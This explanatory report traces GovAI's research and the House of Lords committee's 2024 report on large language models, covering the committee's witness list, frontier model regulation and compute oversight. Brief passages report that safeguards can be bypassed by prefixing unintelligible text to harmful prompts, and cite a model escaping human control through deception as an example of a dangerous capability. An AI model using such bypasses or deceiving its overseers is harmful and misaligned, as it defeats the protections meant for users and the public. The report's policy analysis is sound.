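# GovAI and the House of Lords inquiry into large language models, 2023–24

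## The Lords inquiry and the record of GovAI's part in it

Large language models (LLMs), such as OpenAI's GPT-4, are AI systems that learn from very large collections of text to predict what comes next in a sequence. This enables them to write prose, answer questions and produce computer code. In July 2023 the Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament, opened an inquiry into these models. The committee published its findings on 2 February 2024 in *Large language models and generative AI*. The government had published a White Paper on AI regulation in March 2023, and it hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, while the inquiry was under way.

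The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a research organisation that studies AI policy. At the time of the inquiry, it was working on several of the Committee's questions, including how governments should regulate the most advanced models, how they should oversee the computing power used to train them, and whether developers should release them openly. It is hard to establish how far the Committee drew on that work, partly because one entry in the list of witnesses is unexplained.

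### GovAI

GovAI grew out of two earlier research groups, one founded at Yale in 2016 and the other at Oxford in 2017. Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford, founded GovAI under its present name in 2018, within the university's Future of Humanity Institute. It became an independent non-profit in 2021, and Ben Garfinkel now leads it. It focuses on the threat that general-purpose AI may pose to security, today and in more extreme forms later. Most of its research is on responsible development, regulation, international governance or "compute governance", meaning decisions about who gets access to the chips and other resources that AI needs. It also trains researchers, and its alumni have gone on to policy roles in government and at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

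GovAI's money has come largely from philanthropy. According to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*, by July 2022 it had received nearly $3 million from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, more than $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and more than $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. Most of the Open Philanthropy money was probably a two-year grant of $2,537,600, recommended for research and a "talent pipeline" into the field. That grant seems to date from December 2021, so it would have run out around December 2023, during the Lords inquiry. Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, records a later $3,000,000 for general support, and its *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025) records a further $2,800,000.

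In its account of 2023, GovAI described governments and companies that felt pressure to act on AI but did not know what to do, and complained that there were too few concrete policy proposals. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* calls the year its most productive yet. Some of the work dealt directly with Britain. On 10 January 2024, GovAI and the think tank Demos held a roundtable on national AI strategy. *UK AI Strategy Beyond 2024* (Seger, 2024), the background paper, has a section on the interim report of a House of Commons inquiry into AI governance but none on the Lords inquiry. The omission proves little, since the Lords report came out about three weeks after the roundtable.

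### The inquiry and its evidence

The Committee's standing remit is "to consider the media, digital and the creative industries". It had thirteen members, chaired by Baroness Stowell of Beeston, and a staff of three. Its specialist adviser was Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford who also directed research at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI.

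The Committee announced the inquiry on 7 July 2023 and asked what needed to happen over the next one to three years for the UK to respond to LLMs. Inside Global Tech's *UK House of Lords Announces Inquiry into Large Language Models* (2023) described it as Parliament's first initiative to evaluate the government's "pro-innovation" approach, under which existing regulators oversee AI in their own sectors. This slightly overstates the inquiry's novelty, because a Commons inquiry was already under way. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), published that August, has a section on the White Paper that set out this approach.

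Anyone may send written evidence to a select committee, as the British Academy of Management's guide for academics, *Individual Submissions to Parliamentary Select Committee Inquiries*, explains, and each inquiry sets terms of reference for submissions to address. The committee decides what to accept and normally publishes accepted documents online under reference numbers, which begin with LLM in this inquiry. It can keep a document private, for instance when the sender asks for confidentiality. UK Parliament's inquiry page, *Large language models*, gives the deadline as 11:59pm on 5 September 2023, but the Committee accepted at least one late submission. Carnegie UK (2023), a charitable foundation, apologised for lateness at the start of its submission, which was numbered LLM0096.

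The Committee also asked some bodies directly for evidence. The UK Parliament's list of the inquiry's correspondence includes letters from Baroness Stowell to ten regulators, all dated 14 September 2023, and replies from all ten in October. The same ten bodies have the consecutive evidence numbers LLM0098 to LLM0107, so the Committee evidently filed their replies as written evidence. The list includes no letter to or from GovAI.

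The Committee took oral evidence from 12 September, the date of UK Parliament's first transcript, to 28 November, when Parliament's calendar lists the government's chief scientific adviser and the minister for AI as the final witnesses. The Committee says it heard 41 expert witnesses and reviewed over 900 pages of written evidence. In December its members also met small businesses at the London offices of the software firm Intuit, and visited Google and University College London.

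In the report, a footnote with a Q refers to a numbered question in the oral sessions, and a footnote with an LLM number refers to a written submission. The main text also mentions some witnesses. For example, the Committee recounts the view of Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, that governments have a rare moment of "steerage" over the technology. Other witnesses appear only in footnotes. The Committee also cited published work from outside the oral sessions and written submissions, such as a review by the Competition and Markets Authority and an article in *MIT Technology Review*, so an organisation can appear in the report without having submitted anything.

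### Who wrote LLM0013?

The witness list in the report's second appendix does not include GovAI, under its full or short name, or any researcher known to have worked there. It does include "AI Governance", with the number LLM0013 and no description. That name is close enough to GovAI's full name that the Committee may have shortened it.

In footnote 219, the Committee cites LLM0013 as evidence from OpenAI. This is almost certainly a typing error, because the witness list gives OpenAI's number as LLM0113. The footnote therefore does not establish who wrote LLM0013 or show that the Committee used it.

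A small British consultancy with the same name as the entry is a better candidate than GovAI. According to the AI Data Analytics Network's *Sue Turner OBE*, Turner set up AI Governance Limited in 2020 to advise businesses and policy makers on AI, data ethics and governance. Asians in Tech's *Sue Turner OBE* calls the firm just "AI Governance", as the witness list does. The Big Innovation Centre's *AI in the Boardroom* (2023) records that Turner gave oral evidence to the all-party parliamentary group on AI in a House of Lords committee room in January 2023. Such groups are informal gatherings of members of both Houses and have no connection with select committees, but someone who had spoken to one in January might well have answered a Lords call for evidence in July.

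The Committee's alphabetical list of witnesses also suggests that LLM0013 did not come from GovAI. "AI Governance" is listed under A, but the Centre for the Governance of AI would have belonged under C, near the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Most organisations appear under the names they use themselves, and GovAI does not call itself "AI Governance". Nothing on the public record directly connects Turner's firm with LLM0013, and only the document itself could settle who wrote it. On the available evidence, the consultancy is the more likely author, and there is no good reason to credit the submission to GovAI.

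A GovAI submission is unlikely to appear elsewhere in the published series, because the list accounts for every number from LLM0001 to LLM0120 except LLM0012. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, is an obvious candidate for the missing number, since the Committee marked it as having given both oral and written evidence but printed no number beside its name. The number may instead belong to a document that the Committee withheld or the sender withdrew. The list has other small faults. For example, one part of the appendix marks Hayleigh Bosher, a specialist in intellectual property law at Brunel University, as having given both oral and written evidence, while another marks only oral evidence, next to the numbers of two written submissions.

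The published list has no GovAI submission, but GovAI may have sent a document that the Committee did not publish. The list also does not name the individual authors of submissions from organisations. The entry for LLM0074 reads only "Oxford Internet Institute, University of Oxford", although the document itself, Bean, Kirk and colleagues, *Oxford Internet Institute, University of Oxford—written evidence (LLM0074)*, had six authors. Someone with ties to GovAI could therefore have helped to write another body's evidence without being named in the appendix.

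GovAI's absence from the list of organisations that sent written evidence would not have been strange. Anthropic, a leading LLM developer, is also missing, as is the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank that works on extreme risks. The Committee's remit attracted other kinds of organisation, and more than 25 of those on the list were publishers, news companies, unions of writers and journalists, or bodies that manage copyright. Epoch, a research group close to GovAI's field that studies trends in computing power, did contribute.

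GovAI did take part in British policy consultations by other routes. In a post about computing policy, CLTR refers readers to the recommendations in "GovAI's submission", apparently to the Future of Compute Review, which was run by the government, not Parliament. CLTR's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry* announces that Jess Whittlestone, CLTR's head of AI policy, had co-written evidence for the Commons inquiry. That inquiry, which ended with the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of AI* in May 2024, kept separate records of its evidence, so the Lords list does not show whether GovAI wrote to the Commons. The achievements GovAI highlights on its website include its 2018 research agenda and the work on "cooperative AI" that led to a $15 million philanthropic foundation, but not the Lords inquiry. A short page of highlights would probably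 omit a committee submission anyway.

### Citation, agreement, rejection and omission

There is no GovAI submission to trace through the report, so the comparison has to be between GovAI's publications and the Committee's text. There are four possibilities for any given position.

- **Citation.** The Committee refers to GovAI, in the text or in a footnote, at the point where it discusses the position. This shows that someone on the Committee or its staff knew of the work. It does not show agreement, since a committee may cite a source for a fact, or as an example of a view it rejects.
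- **Uncited agreement.** The Committee reaches the same view as GovAI and gives other sources for it, or none.
- **Rejection.** The Committee considers the position and comes down against it, whether or not it names anyone who holds it. Its treatment of existential risk, meaning a global threat to human life, is of this sort: the Committee called wider concerns about it "exaggerated" and thought it almost certain that no such risk would materialise within three years.
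- **Omission.** The Committee does not discuss the position at all. The cause may be nothing more than scope. The Committee confined itself mainly to LLMs and to the next three years, whereas GovAI also studies dangers that lie further off.

A proposal with several parts can fall under more than one of these. For instance, the Committee might accept that a problem exists but reject the remedy.

Uncited agreement is the easiest of the four to read too much into. Early in the report, the Committee concludes that there are strong domestic and foreign policy arguments for supporting responsible innovation. The footnote to that sentence cites six submissions, from Google and Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, the Market Research Society, the Oxford Internet Institute and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Without any one of them, the Committee would still have had five sources for the same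 conclusion. A contribution influenced the report only if the report would have been different without it, and when many people made the same point, it usually would not have been.

People also had ordinary reasons to make the same points. In its call for evidence, the Committee asked everyone whether LLMs needed a "tailored regulatory approach", what would follow if open-source models proliferated, and at what stage of a system's life intervention would work best. GovAI was studying much the same questions, so its answers were likely to overlap with those of the witnesses even if none of them had read its work. Some may have read it. GovAI's alumni had moved into government and into companies that gave evidence, and an idea that began at GovAI could have reached the Committee under another organisation's name. Researchers also pick up ideas from companies and officials.

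A GovAI citation attached to a recommendation would be stronger evidence of influence. So would a detail that GovAI had proposed and no witness had, such as an unusual definition or a particular numerical threshold. A statement from a member or an official about what they had read would be stronger still. The lack of a citation is weak evidence against influence, because Wooldridge and the Committee's staff could have read GovAI's papers and been persuaded by them without citing them.

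## Frontier model regulation: mandatory tests, licensing and new law

GovAI's fullest statement on regulating the most advanced AI models appeared in July 2023, the month the Lords inquiry opened. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Markus Anderljung of GovAI, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and colleagues argued that self-regulation by AI companies would not protect the public well enough and that governments would have to step in. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee came to a similar view without citing their paper. It recommended compulsory safety tests for some models, with powers to halt a release, but did not propose licences and advised against a large new law on LLMs.

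### GovAI's case

The paper had 24 authors, and at least seven of them worked at AI companies: Jade Leung, Cullen O'Keefe and Miles Brundage at OpenAI, Barnhart and Lewis Ho at Google DeepMind, Eric Horvitz at Microsoft, and Sara Hooker at the research arm of Cohere. The paper cautioned that not every author endorsed every claim, and that they were not writing for their employers. The inquiry heard from all four companies. They could have brought the paper's ideas to the Committee, but they could just as easily have held similar views of their own.

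Anderljung and colleagues define frontier AI as highly capable foundation models (general models that developers can adapt to many tasks) that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. Their examples include a model that enables a non-expert to make a biological weapon and one that escapes human control through deception. The Committee instead defined frontier AI as models that match or exceed the most advanced capabilities of the day. The models it wanted tested, which it called "high-risk high-impact", are closer to what GovAI meant by "frontier".

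In the paper, Anderljung and colleagues base their case for regulation on three problems. One, which they call the unexpected capabilities problem, is that developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and their tests may miss an ability that users later bring out with better prompts, extra tools or further training. The Committee accepted this and saw a "realistic possibility" of sudden leaps in capability, because there is no predictable relationship between the resources that go into a model and the problems it can solve.

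The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot guarantee a model will behave safely, even when they want it to, because users find ways round the safeguards. Lyric Jain, who runs the counter-disinformation firm Logically, told the Committee that safeguards blocked only 15 per cent of prompts related to disinformation. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told it that users could get past a model's safeguards by putting unintelligible text in front of a harmful question. He thought that adding protections to a finished system "just does not work". The Committee asked the AI Safety Institute for ways to encourage systems that are safe by design.

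The remaining problem is proliferation. Dangerous abilities spread when a developer releases a model's weights, someone steals them, or a rival reproduces the work. The Committee also shared this worry, and cited a different GovAI paper, on open release, when discussing it.

### Standards, reporting and compliance

Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to set up a process for writing safety standards, require developers to register and report on their work, and make sure developers comply.

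The Committee went at least as far as GovAI on standards. It made accredited standards and common auditing methods the immediate priority for regulation, and wanted the AI Safety Institute to develop benchmarks for high-risk models with industry, regulators and civil society. Its reasons were more commercial than GovAI's. It argued that clear standards would clarify businesses' legal position and help Britain build an AI auditing industry. Its sources on this were bodies such as the British Standards Institution and the Royal Academy of Engineering.

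The Committee asked for less reporting than GovAI did. Developers would share their test results with the government, and the main regulators would gain standard powers to gather information and carry out audits. But the Committee proposed no register of frontier developers and no duty to tell anyone before training a model. Registration in GovAI's scheme is meant to let officials follow development as it happens. Under the Committee's scheme, they might hear of a model only when it was ready for testing.

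In the paper, Anderljung and colleagues discuss three ways to secure compliance without committing to one: voluntary certification, a supervisory authority that could punish breaches, and licensing, which would require developers to get official permission to deploy a frontier model or even to train one.

They also suggest some initial standards. Before release, a developer would assess a model's dangerous capabilities and how well people can control it, and would have outside experts examine it. The developer would then follow an agreed protocol for deciding, based on the level of risk, whether and how to release the model. After release, it would monitor for new information and respond to it. The Committee left nearly all such detail to the AI Safety Institute and did not say who should run the tests or what result should stop a release, although Adriano Koshiyama of the audit firm Holistic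 AI had warned that agreeing a pass mark would be hard.

### What the Committee meant by mandatory tests

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give Britain early access to their models for safety research. The Committee welcomed such promises but thought it "naïve" to expect them to be enough in the long term. OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive that November and taken him back within days, which showed that the people a government makes a deal with can change suddenly. Britain also had no testing agreements with Chinese firms, which the Committee expected to produce highly capable models. The Committee also noted that the United States had just moved from voluntary commitments to compulsory sharing of safety test information, under an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

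The Committee did not define a "high-risk high-impact" model. It listed size, computing power, cost, general capability and specific dangerous capabilities as possible measures, but judged none a perfect guide. It thought capability was probably the most important and the hardest to measure, and recommended a combination of measures that could change with the technology.

The Committee wanted the government to be able to make developers follow safety recommendations, suspend a release and, where there was a credible threat to public safety, recall a model from the market or order websites to take it down. It did not specify a penalty for a developer that refused to run the tests. Elsewhere it called for "meaningful sanctions" against serious wrongdoing, but that recommendation concerns the existing regulators and gives no amounts.

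The Committee mentioned licensing of AI models only in a footnote, in the headline of a Bloomberg article about OpenAI's support for the idea. It cited the article as evidence that large technology firms were leading many of the calls for testing. The Committee did not discuss licensing or explain why it left it out, so it did not address GovAI's proposal rather than rejecting it.

If the regulator does nothing, a developer that needs a licence has to wait, while one that faces only a power of suspension can release its product. A slow or understaffed regulator therefore delays products under licensing and lets dangerous ones through under the Committee's approach. Compulsory testing reduces this difference if developers must finish the tests and hand over the results before release. The Committee seems to have intended this, since it wrote of "pre-release safety requirements", but its recommendation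 sets no deadline.

### New powers without a large new law

Although the Committee asked for these powers, it concluded that "extensive primary legislation aimed solely at LLMs" was not appropriate at present, because the technology was too new, the uncertainties were too great and a law might stifle innovation. Primary legislation means an Act of Parliament. Ministers cannot normally order a company to withdraw a product unless a law lets them, and the Committee had found that existing law offered few options. When it asked what would happen if a developer released a very risky model, Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, suggested that the developer might have broken some existing rule. The Committee pointed out that the Health and Safety Executive and some other bodies had comparable powers, but none suited to LLMs.

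The two positions are consistent if "extensive" and "solely" have their ordinary meanings. The Committee had set out to consider a comprehensive law on foundation models and treated wider AI law as outside its scope. A short Act that allowed a public body to require tests and stop releases would not be extensive, nor would a few clauses in a broader bill. This is the most natural reading, but the Committee did not say which legal instrument it had in mind.

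Timing also helps explain the combination. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told members that AI had no tests comparable even to the first stage of a medical trial. OpenAI described the scientific measurement of frontier risks as "nascent". An Act that prescribed particular tests in 2024 would have fixed methods in which experts had little confidence. The AI Safety Institute could develop the tests first and Parliament could make them compulsory later. The argument for delaying the emergency powers is weaker, because a minister may need to stop a plainly dangerous release before anyone has agreed on a full set of tests. The Committee set no timetable for the tests or the powers, which made it easy for ministers to agree in principle and wait.

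Witnesses disagreed about how soon to regulate. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, wanted to start early and thought medicine and aviation showed that fast-moving technology could be regulated. The Glenlead Centre feared Britain would end up following other countries' rules if it had none of its own. Rachel Coldicutt of the consultancy Careful Industries saw danger both in hasty rules and in waiting until harmful business models were entrenched. She preferred strong direction from government, backed by measures to prevent harm. The Oxford Internet Institute thought primary legislation would help in some areas, but that the government first needed a clearer picture of standards and regulatory gaps.

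GovAI's main proposal was for rules on a small class of dangerous models. It did not depend on a comprehensive law for all LLMs, so none of this amounts to rejecting it.

### Why the Committee was cautious

The Committee thought the government had already moved too far towards "a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety", and traced this shift through 2023. In April ministers announced a £100 million taskforce to build up Britain's own AI capabilities and encourage the use of safe models. By September it had become the Frontier AI Taskforce, a name that reflected its work on risk, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute. Meanwhile the government disbanded its AI Council and the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, both of which had worked on the benefits of AI as well as its dangers.

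Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, described this as a pivot into "the tunnel of safety and security risks". McLean replied that the work remained balanced even if the rhetoric had changed. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the taskforce, argued that the national security problems were urgent and that the country should deal with them before turning to the opportunities. The Committee sided mostly with Hall, but it did not regard safety and commercial success as opposites. Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai had told it that people often learn the skills needed for safety work by building commercial models, so a country without an AI industry would struggle to lead on safety.

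A second worry was regulatory capture. The Committee said this might happen through lobbying, or because officials without technical knowledge come to depend on a few private experts. The rules could then keep new competitors out. Andreessen Horowitz warned against a "government-protected cartel" built on speculative claims about risk. As an investor in technology companies, it had an interest in light regulation, but Neil Lawrence of Cambridge also saw "a very serious danger" of capture. The Committee also noted the complaint that the people who warned most loudly about catastrophe were often those who had built the models. It did not mention GovAI here, but a paper on licensing with authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft is an obvious target for that complaint.

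The Committee's risk estimates gave it some reason both to encourage tests and to avoid haste. It took its scale from the government's National Risk Register, in which a catastrophe means more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in losses. It thought an LLM might help someone release a biological or chemical agent, future models might power destructive cyber attacks, and a model connected to water or electricity systems might suddenly fail. It judged catastrophes of this size unlikely within three years (by early 2027), but did not rule them out. The security risks it expected sooner, such as fraud and terrorist propaganda, ranged from minor to moderate on the same scale, meaning no more than 200 deaths.

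The Committee considered existential risk even more distant, and thought it highly likely that none would materialise within a decade. Phil Blunsom, Cohere's chief scientist, saw no strong existential risk from LLMs. Russell agreed that LLMs were not on the direct path to superintelligence, because they could not make and carry out long-term plans. But he would not say with certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to overcome such shortcomings. The Committee's figures are judgements based on testimony and published work, and it described its classification of risks as approximate.

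McLean also confirmed that an AI catastrophe, unlike a pandemic, had no agreed warning signs. The Committee called this an "intelligence blind spot", and it is the strongest link between the report and GovAI's paper. If dangerous abilities can appear without warning, a low estimate of the risk over three years is a poor reason to postpone testing, because testing is how anyone would find out that the estimate was wrong.

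### Licensing and established firms

Getting a licence takes money and time, which a large company can spare more easily than a new one. Anderljung and colleagues address this mainly by limiting what licensing would cover. Their proposals concern frontier models, so most AI developers would not need a licence. Even at the frontier, they regard licensing as justified only for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and milder regulation looks inadequate. They thought requiring licences for the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger. They also recognise the risk of regulatory capture, and want regulators to have enough expertise and resources of their own.

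This reply works well for a start-up that builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model. It is weaker for a young company that wants to compete with OpenAI directly, since that company would need the licence and would have less money to spend on getting it. The Competition and Markets Authority had told the government that good outcomes required "a range of models pushing at the frontier", both open and closed, and the Committee quoted this with approval. Compulsory tests raise a milder version of the same problem. The Committee therefore insisted that its test metrics not create undue barriers to the market, especially for providers of open-access models.

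It also suggested guarding against regulatory capture by measuring how new rules affect competition, inviting outside criticism of policies, training officials in the technology and consulting the public on proposed technical standards. These measures would be useful under either licensing or compulsory testing, and they fit with GovAI's demand for capable regulators.

### The government's response and the position since

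The government replied on 17 April 2024. Donelan (2024), the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, agreed that it was too early for primary legislation aimed only at LLMs. She also accepted that "some binding measures will ultimately be required" for developers of highly capable general-purpose systems. Ministers had already made a ten-page case for such measures in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's February response to the White Paper consultation. Donelan promised an update on the new measures by the end of the year.

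Donelan did not commit the government to compulsory tests or respond to the proposed powers to suspend, recall or take down a model. Her examples of binding measures were transparency and accountability. Her reply did strengthen the case for regulating developers, because the government's early findings suggested that existing law made it hard to hold them to account for some of the risks they create. Businesses that used a model could be liable for faults from its training, which they could neither understand nor correct. On regulatory capture, she said only that staff joining the AI Safety Institute's research unit had to declare conflicts of interest, which the department would manage.

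Stowell (2024) replied for the Committee on 2 May. The government had first told the press that it did "not accept" the Committee's findings, and she found more common ground than that had led her to expect. She welcomed the work on safety tests for high-risk models but did not press Donelan to make them compulsory. Her complaints were mainly about copyright and regulatory capture. On capture, she wanted safeguards that went beyond declaring interests. Three months after publishing its report, the Committee was pushing harder against AI companies' influence on policy than for legal powers over their models.

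The government changed before Donelan's deadline arrived. Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models, and in the King's Speech that month the new government said it would seek to establish suitable legislation. On 21 November Stowell moved that the Lords "takes note" of her Committee's report (House of Lords, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024). Such a motion lets members debate a subject without deciding anything, so it placed no duty on ministers. Lord Vallance, a minister in Donelan's old department and McLean's predecessor as chief scientific adviser, replied for the government.

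Parliament had passed no law requiring safety tests for frontier models by the end of 2025. The AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, still needed developers' agreement to test their models before release. It is uncertain whether ministers have made progress with a bill during 2026. A law that only required developers to publish information about their models would fulfil part of what Donelan described, but it would not meet the Committee's recommendation, which requires both a duty to test and a power to act on the results.

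## Compute as a means of oversight and as a national resource

To require safety tests for the most powerful models, a government has to identify those models, preferably before developers finish building them. GovAI's researchers proposed doing this by measuring compute, the chips and infrastructure used to train and run AI. A government that knows who is using very large amounts of compute can question those developers, set conditions or cut off their supply. It can also buy compute for universities and small firms that cannot afford enough. GovAI wrote about both oversight and supply and wanted to link them, while the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee wrote mainly about supply.

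### GovAI's case for monitoring compute

GovAI had given the British government its views almost a year before the Lords inquiry opened. The Future of Compute Review, which advised ministers on the country's computing needs, had called for evidence, and Heim and Anderljung (2022) replied for GovAI in *Future of Compute Review*. They argued that AI systems tend to perform better when developers train them with more compute, and that a more capable system can do more good and more harm. The amount of compute is therefore a rough guide to how much care a system needs. The quality of the training data also matters, but there was no agreed way to measure it.

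Heim and Anderljung's main proposal for oversight was "tiered access", under which researchers who wanted more government-provided compute would face a stricter review of how they planned to foresee and prevent harm. They also proposed that any public facility host models that outsiders could study through a controlled interface, without downloading them.

The review, published in March 2023, recommended investment but had only a short paragraph on the risks of compute-intensive AI. Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues (2023), in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, called this a missed opportunity. Heim and Anderljung were among the five signatories, but GovAI's web page for the response describes the views as the authors' own. The group repeated the call for tiered access. It also suggested that firms renting out compute should check who their largest customers are, and that AI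 companies should report training runs above a very high threshold. Reporting could begin as a voluntary pilot, and companies might later have to apply for a licence.

Whittlestone and colleagues thought compute hardware suited regulation because it was "centralised, easily quantified, and hard to duplicate". Girish Sastry, Heim and others developed the argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, which appeared later in February 2024 than the Lords report and so cannot have influenced it. The paper describes compute as detectable, excludable, quantifiable and produced by a concentrated supply chain. A large training run can be detected because it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. A supplier can exclude customers by refusing to sell them chips or switching off their access, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. Anyone who knows the type of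 chip and the hours of use can estimate the number of calculations. Very few companies make the most advanced chips, so a regulator would have few suppliers to watch.

### Customer checks by cloud providers

Most AI developers rent their compute from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that these companies check large customers much as banks check theirs. The paper came out in October 2023, while the Committee was hearing witnesses, but its recommendations were for the US government.

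Cloud companies already record which type of chip each customer uses, and for how many hours, for billing. They could use these records to calculate a customer's total number of operations. If an order was likely to take a customer past the threshold, the company would verify the customer's identity, directors and ultimate owners, and ask what the compute was for. It would keep records and tell the government about customers that matched an official high-risk profile. For customers whose use grew unexpectedly, Egan and Heim suggested warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access. None of this would require the cloud company to see the customer's code or data.

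They suggested starting with a threshold at about the level of GPT-4, which had cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of models would have met it. They expected most customers to be far below or well above the threshold, so few would be near enough to it to need close monitoring.

The comparison with banking also revealed difficulties. US banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers split up their deposits to avoid this. An AI developer could likewise divide a project among several accounts or cloud companies, or hide behind a shell company. Cloud companies could catch more of this by sharing information, but competition law might restrict them. They may also find it hard to tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. The rules would also need enforcement, since few US banks complied with their reporting duties until a $500,000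 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Egan and Heim accepted that the scheme would miss some small, specialised models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons.

The scheme would give most power to the United States, where most of the large cloud companies are based. Britain could impose checks at home, but developers could avoid them by renting compute abroad. The Committee was advising British ministers, so it had less reason than Congress to take up the idea.

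### Calculating training compute

Compute thresholds usually refer to the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic calculations, in a training run. For a standard LLM, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the words or fragments of words in its training data. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

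Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is nearly four times the threshold in the EU's AI Act, 10^25 FLOP. Above that level, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which its developer must assess and reduce. But it is less than two-fifths of 10^26 FLOP, the main reporting threshold under the since-revoked US executive order of October 2023, so the model fell under only the EU rules. The largest version of Llama 2, Meta's leading model during the Lords inquiry, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 2 trillion tokens. Its training took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, far below both thresholds.

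The main practical advantage of a compute threshold is that developers can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, because they choose the model's size and the amount of data in advance. They cannot test a model's abilities until it has been at least partly trained.

### Compute in the Lords report

The Committee put compute first among the things Britain needed in order to benefit from LLMs. The government had announced £900 million in March 2023 for a very powerful "exascale" supercomputer and an AI Research Resource, a national pool of computers for AI research. It added £500 million that November. The Committee welcomed the money but noted that Microsoft alone was investing £2.5 billion in British data centres over three years.

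Zoubin Ghahramani of Google DeepMind told members that the public investment provided the right "ingredients" for British innovation. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, names him as the lead reviewer of the UK Future of Compute Review. The Committee also cited the review, which GovAI's researchers had criticised for neglecting oversight, when it argued for more capacity.

Other witnesses discussed access to compute. Muffy Calder, a computer scientist at Glasgow and a former chief scientific adviser for Scotland, wanted a "national resource" with fair access for academics, who could no longer afford much research on LLMs. Jeremy Silver of Digital Catapult, which supports technology businesses, thought the government could not match the largest companies' spending but could open its computers to smaller firms. Rachel Coldicutt of Careful Industries warned about the strain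 on local electricity grids. The Committee recommended giving researchers and small businesses access to high-end facilities on fair terms, and offering incentives for private investment in compute that were designed to make the best use of energy.

GovAI also wanted to narrow the gap between universities and companies. Heim and Anderljung had pointed out that private laboratories had built every AI system to set a new record for training compute since 2016. But they asked whether researchers might do better with money they could spend on staff or data instead, and they wanted safety conditions on the largest allocations. The Committee attached no such conditions to its recommendations on access. It shared the goal of narrowing the gap, but it could also draw on Calder's testimony and the government's own review, so the agreement is weak evidence of GovAI's influence.

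In its chapter on regulation, the Committee discussed compute as a tool of oversight, but only as one of the measures that might be combined to choose which models to test. It did not suggest a figure. It described the US order as applying to "the most powerful AI systems" and did not mention the order's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

The Committee drew on the Oxford Internet Institute's evidence for the idea of a combination. In it, Bean and colleagues reported other experts' suggestions that rules for open models might depend on capability, number of parameters or training time. They presented these as alternatives, so the Committee seems to have gone further than its source by combining them. Bean and colleagues also listed "bans on large compute runs" among possible interventions before training. They noted that such bans would stop unsafe models from ever existing, but that it was hard to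 know in advance which risks would emerge.

Jakob Mökander, one of this submission's six authors, had been a research fellow at GovAI, and the submission cites a GovAI report on the international effects of EU law. It does not cite GovAI on thresholds, however, or show who wrote which passage. GovAI's thinking may have reached the Committee through this submission, but these links are not evidence that the idea of using compute did.

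A statistic in the report has a clearer link to GovAI. The Committee wrote, citing a government paper, that the compute used in training had grown by a factor of 55 million over the past decade. Heim and Anderljung had used the same figure in 2022, taking it from a study Heim co-wrote with Jaime Sevilla and others. The government probably took it from that study too. If so, the report used a GovAI researcher's work without naming him as the source, though that work was a measurement and not a policy proposal.

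### Epoch's evidence

The Committee visibly used Epoch's submission, naming Epoch in the main text and drawing on its estimates in three places. The submission was LLM0002, which the Committee's footnotes misprint as "LLM002".

In its chapter on future trends, the Committee cited Epoch's estimate that developing a state-of-the-art model could cost between $600 million and $3 billion over the next three years. Epoch also expected developers to run out of high-quality public data, such as books and scientific articles, in the same period. They would then have to use poorer sources or find new techniques. Ghahramani told members that researchers were studying machine-generated data as a substitute, but that this data might degrade the information available to everyone.

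The Committee cited Epoch again when it considered whether Britain should have a "sovereign" LLM, which the government would control and run on secure computers. Epoch estimated that building and maintaining the infrastructure would cost $300–600 million. Renting enough cloud compute to train a model might cost $40–100 million, though the Committee warned that it might not be possible to rent that much. Egan and Heim's figure for GPT-4 falls within the range for renting.

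Epoch's influence on the recommendation is harder to judge. The Committee advised against developing a model from scratch because it considered the research ill-suited to government, and suggested commissioning one from an outside company. It had said that value for money would be key, but did not give cost as its reason. Lord Tarassenko, quoted in The Stack, later made cost the main objection. He thought it would be "pointless" for Britain to compete with American companies on models as large as GPT-4, and preferred to support medium-sized models trained on British data.

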